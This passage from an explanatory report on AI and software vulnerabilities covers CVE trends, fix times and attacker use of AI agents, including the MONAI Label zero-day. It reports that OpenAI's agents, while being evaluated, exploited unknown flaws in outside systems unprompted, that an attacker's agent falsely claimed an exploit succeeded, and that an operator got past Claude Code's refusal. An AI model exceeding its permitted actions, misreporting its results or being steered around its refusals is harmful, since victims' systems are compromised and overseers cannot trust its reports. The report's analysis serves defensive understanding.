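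The number of programs to search has grown too. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google tracked more than 1,500 vulnerabilities related to AI in 2026, including 782 in software that coordinates AI agents. These are flaws in AI products, whether people or AI found them, and many of the products barely existed a few years ago. AI has probably caused much of the rise in records, but we can't tell from the catalogue whether it caused a quarter of the rise or nearly all of it.

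### Whether AI finds more dangerous flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also found that disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Many came from a few vendors, including Oracle and Totolink, which makes software for routers.

Google then found that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Lbath and colleagues seem to disagree, because they found that records naming an AI as the finder were rated high or critical in severity about as often as other records.

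Google's own risk ratings help reconcile the two results:

| Google's rating | Likely found by AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder | 3% | 3% |

If the remainder consists of flaws rated high or critical, AI found them no more often than other methods did, and the results differ only in the split between low and medium ratings. A flaw that lets an attacker run code is serious, but it may be hard to reach or need an unusual setting. Google reserves its high rating for flaws that attackers can exploit reliably and without a major obstacle.

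The comparison groups also differ. Lbath and colleagues compared AI discoveries with other flaws from the same issuers, while Google compared them with everything else in the catalogue. Google thinks its result largely reflects researchers choosing to aim AI agents at critical infrastructure. If half of all flaws in such software allow remote attacks, about half of the flaws AI finds there would too, even if AI were no better than people at finding dangerous flaws.

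Google's figures are therefore more useful for judging what AI discoveries add to the public record, while Lbath and colleagues' figures are more useful for judging whether AI finds worse flaws in similar software. Neither study could identify all the AI discoveries, and developers may be more willing to advertise a tool when it finds something serious.

curl's experience is closer to the milder picture. In May, Stenberg noted that every vulnerability found in curl in the last few years had been low or medium, and that the last one rated high dated from October 2023. But in October 2026, according to Stenberg, in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, curl brought a release forward by a few weeks because of one "rather significant flaw". The release also fixed 21 less serious ones.

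### The time to fix

So far, the surge has not clearly slowed repairs. The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives them 120 days to fix each flaw. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

Chrome's developers have become slightly faster at fixing bugs reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025, and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI finder took 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues do not explain the difference, but AI reports often include a working test case, which can save developers time.

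These medians leave out the reports that nobody has fixed. If a vendor repairs 100 flaws in 100 days each and ignores another 1,000, its median is still 100 days. The Zero Day Initiative's deadline also puts vendors under pressure that a volunteer project does not face, and none of the advisories in the sample credits an AI system. The steady median is therefore good evidence about vendors that receive a manageable number of reports, but weak evidence about the thousands of unfixed reports from bulk programmes.

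In the last quarter of the sample, however, the median reached 148 days, the highest in the series and above the 120-day deadline. That figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws, so it could easily be due to chance. If the median stays that high in 2027, it would suggest that vendors are falling behind.

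## What attackers have done so far

Attackers rarely explain their methods, so the evidence on how they use AI comes mostly from companies that run the models, sell security services or come across an attacker's server. In most of the reported cases, AI sped up attacks that people already knew how to carry out. Attackers have also used AI to write exploits for patched flaws, and in one well-documented case their AI agents found a zero-day and used it to break in.

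### Familiar attacks, carried out faster

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which an AI agent reportedly carried out most of the operation, from exploring networks to stealing data. CSIS calls it one of the first confirmed cases of its kind and says a Chinese state-sponsored group was probably responsible. Tech Jacks Solutions, a cybersecurity news service, reports about 30 targets, citing Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic could see how the attackers used its model, which is better evidence of AI's role than the victims' systems could provide, but outsiders cannot check it. CSIS mentions no new vulnerability in its account and gives no details of the victims' defences.

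CSIS considers another case more typical, in which a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 with the help of Claude Code and ChatGPT. The AI tools examined hundreds of servers and helped the operator revise exploits quickly, but the operator directed every stage. Claude Code at first refused to take part, but the operator got past the refusal and began the live attack in 40 minutes.

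By autumn 2026, some attackers were leaving much more to the agents. Several used Cairn, a free open-source framework that coordinates AI agents working towards a goal written in plain language. *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that four security companies documented attacks with Cairn within about two months. One was Google, which saw it in intrusions at US aerospace companies, according to *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026).

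Another was Gambit Security, which studied a group that broke into online retailers for money. KBY Technologies' *Amazon* reports that the group used Cairn in at least 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies to some degree. Gambit put the cost at $25 a target. If each of the 105 attacks cost that much, the group spent about $2,600, or less than $100 for each company it compromised, which is low enough that it could afford to fail about three times in four.

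Artex, a similar tool, works with any language model. Greig reports that attackers used it against South Korean and Japanese financial institutions. He also reports that Microsoft found Chinese state-backed attackers using it against ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computers.

Many of these agents try to exploit flaws that are years old. *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems*, from the security company Hunt.io, lists eight known vulnerabilities in one operator's workflow, including Shellshock, from 2014, and Log4Shell, from 2021. A server still vulnerable to either has missed years of updates. The operator's confirmed successes included obtaining data from an education platform and gaining control of a database in a university's campus-card system.

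False positives waste attackers' time too. One of the operator's agents reported without evidence that it had exploited a flaw, and later agents treated this as fact. More than 27 follow-up tests failed, but the system kept assigning work that depended on the supposed success.

Other agents targeted passwords. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign in which they took over 85 accounts by trying variations on employees' identifiers. They also broke in through server flaws that ordinary external testing could have revealed. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* reports that an operator known as knaithe had less success with full automation. The operator's agents, which ran on a DeepSeek model, mapped the targets but stalled when they had to log in, so knaithe continued by hand.

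The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" in the incidents it reviewed (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*). The agents also used common tools, but attackers could now keep up fast, persistent attacks at low cost. Some attacks took services offline, and others gave the attackers a foothold in the network.

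### Exploits for patched flaws

In November 2026, Google reported that an AI framework had written exploits in real attacks, a task that takes more skill than running someone else's. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, says the framework exploited patched flaws without human input. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, adds that state-backed groups and criminals were adopting systems of several cooperating agents.

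In the laboratory, models had already written exploits from public patches. The new finding is that attackers have used this ability. This finding does not show that the agents could defeat a well-maintained system, which would already have the patches. Google also has a commercial interest, since its short notice about the findings, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), promotes its own AI defences.

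Six months earlier, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) had described attackers preparing such exploits in bulk. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thought the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI, but did not connect the work to a particular victim.

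### A zero-day exploit that may never have been used

The same report from May 2026 describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Several criminal groups were planning to use it against many targets at once. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, and it let an intruder skip the second step of a two-step login. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

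Google inferred AI's role from the exploit's code, which had long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook style and an invented severity score. These are good signs that a language model wrote the exploit, but weaker evidence of who found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google nonetheless has "high confidence" that AI helped find the flaw and write the exploit.

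The flaw itself fits that view. A developer had added an exception to the login code that trusted something it should not have. A fuzzer would probably miss a logic flaw like this, but a model that reads the code can detect that the exception contradicts the purpose of the login.

The targets required a second login step, so they would have been better protected than most targets in the Cairn attacks. The exploit bypassed only that step, so an attacker still had to steal a valid username and password.

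### The zero-day in MONAI Label

The strongest evidence that attackers' agents can find a zero-day comes from a September 2026 attack on East Asian universities, which Amazon made public on 20 November. Amazon's investigators found the attacker's Cairn server exposed on the internet with no password. They could read the operator's prompts and the agents' output, so they did not have to infer AI's role from the code's style.

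The operator supplied a list of addresses and the goal "obtain shell access", which means the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents then chose their own methods. Over about 48 hours from 8 September, they attacked targets with very different protection:

| Target | Known protection | Agents' effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university's database server | No password needed to connect to the database | 148 actions over about 16 hours | No control of the machine |
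| A university server with graphics processors | Passwords | More than 30,000 login attempts in over six hours | No working login |
| A server running MONAI Label | No login in the software's default set-up | About 11 minutes until the agents could write files | Full control in a later session |

The first two targets had databases that accepted anyone, so they were not well defended, although KBY Technologies calls them "hardened-looking". The agents failed because they could not get from the database to the machine it ran on. They tried several known techniques, then moved on to other services on the same network, also without success.

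Attackers' AI agents found a zero-day in MONAI Label, a program research teams use to mark up medical scans for training AI models. The agents mapped the program's functions and found one that accepted uploads without checking where it saved them. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) reports that this let someone without an account write files outside the intended folder. The flaw is rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity in its catalogue entry.

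The 11 minutes cover the time from mapping the program to writing the first file. They exclude the many hours the agents spent on other targets and the later session in which they took control of the server. Like the $50 cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw, this figure covers only the successful attempt.

Amazon is highly confident that the flaw was a zero-day, because it found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of it. The program's maintainers confirmed the flaw. It was a well-known type of mistake in a program whose latest release dated from 2024, so finding it was probably much easier than finding the flaws in OpenBSD or FFmpeg. It fits the British agency's description of familiar weaknesses, even though this instance was new.

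Amazon has only moderate confidence that the operator had links to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time zone and the choice of targets. It believes the operator used the flaw to enter a second university, but has not confirmed this. No one has published an independent analysis of the Cairn server.

The maintainers merged a fix into the source code on 19 October but had not released a version containing it by 21 November. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue on 23 November and gave US federal agencies until 26 November to deal with it (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*). Unless a new version appeared in those few days, agencies using the program had to apply the source fix themselves, require a login or cut off outside access.

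While being evaluated in July 2026, OpenAI's agents found and used previously unknown flaws in outside systems without instructions from an attacker, according to Lbath and colleagues.

### Several finders, one secret

In the MONAI Label case, the attackers found the flaw first. In the PHP case of autumn 2026, three parties reported the same flaw within six weeks. Amazon's network of decoy servers, MadPot, detected attempts to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Lbath and colleagues do not say whether the attackers found the flaw independently, used AI or learned of it from a leak.

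Once attacks have started, some attackers already know about the flaw, and keeping it secret prevents users from protecting themselves. But publishing the details before a fix is ready may help many more attackers. Each additional person who finds the flaw makes this choice between secrecy and publication more likely to arise, because that person may be an attacker or may tell someone else.

The chance that someone else will find a flaw during a 90-day disclosure period depends heavily on the rate of rediscovery. The older estimate that others rediscover 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year implies a chance of about 1.4%. The two further reports of the PHP flaw averaged one every three weeks. If independent finders kept reporting it at that average rate, about four would do so in 90 days, and the chance that none would is e^(−90/21), or about 1.4%.

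The PHP flaw is an extreme case that drew attention because so many people found it. Most flaws probably fall between these two rates. But 90 days may be too long to assume that nobody else will notice a flaw that current AI tools find easily.

### Whether attacks come sooner

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that in 2025 the first known attack on a flaw came, on average, a week before the patch. Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in how soon flaws enter CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and VulnCheck also sees no trend. Each uses a different measure:

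| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant's average | Patch | First observed attack | 63 days in 2018–19, 5 days in 2023, about −7 days in 2025 |
| CISA catalogue | CVE record | Listing as exploited | Median of 2 to 5 days each year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck's share | No interval | Day of disclosure | Share already exploited is flat |
| Public exploit code | CVE record | First published exploit | Median of 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025, 5 days in 2026 |

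Mandiant uses a mean, which a few extreme cases can change a lot. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth 88 days before it. The mean is −7 days, but the median is 2 days. Such extreme cases do occur, as in an older study cited by Lbath and colleagues, where zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before disclosure.

The measured interval also depends on the start and end points chosen. Reports of attacks on Copy Fail appeared 29 days after its fix entered the kernel, whereas the attack on MONAI Label came about 40 days before its maintainers merged a fix. Yet CISA added Copy Fail to its catalogue nine days after its CVE record, and the MONAI Label flaw about a week or less after its CVE record. The two cases look alike by the catalogue measure because it partly reflects how quickly officials learn of and record an attack.

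The catalogue analysis also includes only flaws listed within 90 days of their CVE record. If AI led attackers to exploit a flaw after 60 days instead of six months, that flaw would enter the sample and could raise the median. About 24% to 30% of each year's entries appeared in the catalogue on or before the day of the CVE record, again with no trend.

The number of flaws that attackers exploit by the day of disclosure can grow even while VulnCheck's share stays flat. If VulnCheck counts twice as many flaws, the same share means twice as many exploited ones. The delay in public exploit code is even harder to interpret, because attackers don't have to publish what they write.

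All of these measures miss attacks that nobody detects. They also don't count how many attackers use a flaw after the first one. If AI allowed a hundred groups instead of one to exploit a flaw on its third day, the time to the first attack would stay the same.

The periods these data cover limit what they can show about AI. Most of the fall in Mandiant's average happened by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software, and Mandiant's latest estimate predates the models of 2026. The catalogue analysis covers CVE records only up to mid-July 2026, before the reported Cairn attacks that autumn.

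Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded in September 2026 that AI was "measurably changing the pace" of exploitation as well as discovery. This conflicts with Lbath and colleagues' reading, unless "pace" means the number of attacks rather than the delay before them. Google's conclusion supports Mandiant's estimate, but the two are not fully independent because they come from the same company.

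Lbath and colleagues suggest that the delays may have stayed steady because defenders handled more flaws without slowing down, or because attackers are not yet using AI widely or in ways the records capture. They found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. The autumn cases suggest that this use is growing, but a list of incidents cannot show how large the share is.

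### How much time restrictions buy

An attacker who cannot use a restricted model can wait for an open-weight one to catch up. Lbath and colleagues estimated from security benchmarks that this takes 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10 months. AISI and Epoch AI put the delay at 4 to 7 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, judged that GLM 5.3 was about four months behind the best American models.

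Benchmark scores do not show when attackers start using a model, because attackers may need time to build the software around it. Free frameworks such as Cairn shorten the time this takes.

Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. A lead of four to eight months from then would end between August and December. A company with its own security engineers can fix many flaws in that time, as Mozilla did with Firefox. Open-source maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic reported by November.

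Users also need time to install the fixes. According to an older study of company computers cited by Lbath and colleagues, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. So even if a developer fixed a flaw on the first day of a six-month lead, more than a tenth of machines could still be vulnerable when the lead ended.

Restrictions on public models are easier to get around than a ban on access. Google's May report describes services that sell anonymous access to leading models, using automated account registration and free-trial abuse. Some AI companies now check the identity of customers who want help with security work, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether this reduces misuse.

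None of the attacks described above is known to have used a model restricted to selected partners. The British agency says attackers combine agent frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold model access. These tools are evidently good enough to attack poorly maintained systems. Withholding the strongest models probably does more to protect well-defended systems, where weaker models are more likely to fail.

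### Why old methods still pay

Even a skilled attacker with access to a strong model may have little reason to look for a zero-day. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware, and that weaknesses in how organisations verify identity played a part in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. These figures suggest that attackers can often log in without exploiting a software flaw, though they cover only detected intrusions and so may understate the use of zero-days.

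A stolen password has practical advantages over an exploit. The attacker looks like an employee, the target program doesn't crash, and the same method works on software from any maker. A zero-day can lose much of its value once a defender detects it, so an attacker may save it for a target they can't reach any other way.

Attackers can use old flaws with little effort because exploits are often public and many organisations leave the flaws unpatched for months. An attacker who needs only one victim out of a hundred can try known flaws on all of them before searching for new ones.

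AI also makes these older methods more effective. According to CSIS, Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on phishing messages written by AI as on ordinary ones. The security company CrowdStrike expects moderately resourced groups to benefit most, because they are skilled enough to recognise mistakes in a model's output but previously lacked the staff to attack many organisations at once.

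### No confirmed attack using AI for binaries or side channels

Google's May report describes the closest known case to attackers using AI for reverse engineering. A group Google tracks as UNC2814 asked a model to act as a binary security expert and used it to look for flaws in embedded devices, including TP-Link router firmware. Google describes this as research and reports no working exploit or victim from it.

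No public report up to early December 2026 appears to confirm an attack in which AI reverse engineered the target's software. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, because attackers can study a binary on their own computers, and an exploit found with a decompiler may look the same to the victim as one found by hand. Amazon saw the work of the Cairn agents only because the operator had left the server open.

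There also appears to be no confirmed attack in which AI extracted a secret through a side channel. Google mentions only the possibility, in describing an attacker who used AI to try to identify the exact computer a valuable target owned. It noted that such research often comes before a tailored exploit or a search for side channels. Again, the lack of confirmed cases doesn't prove that there have been none, but it is less surprising here, because many demonstrated side-channel attacks require physical access or a malicious app on the victim's phone, and an attacker who can get a password has an easier way in.
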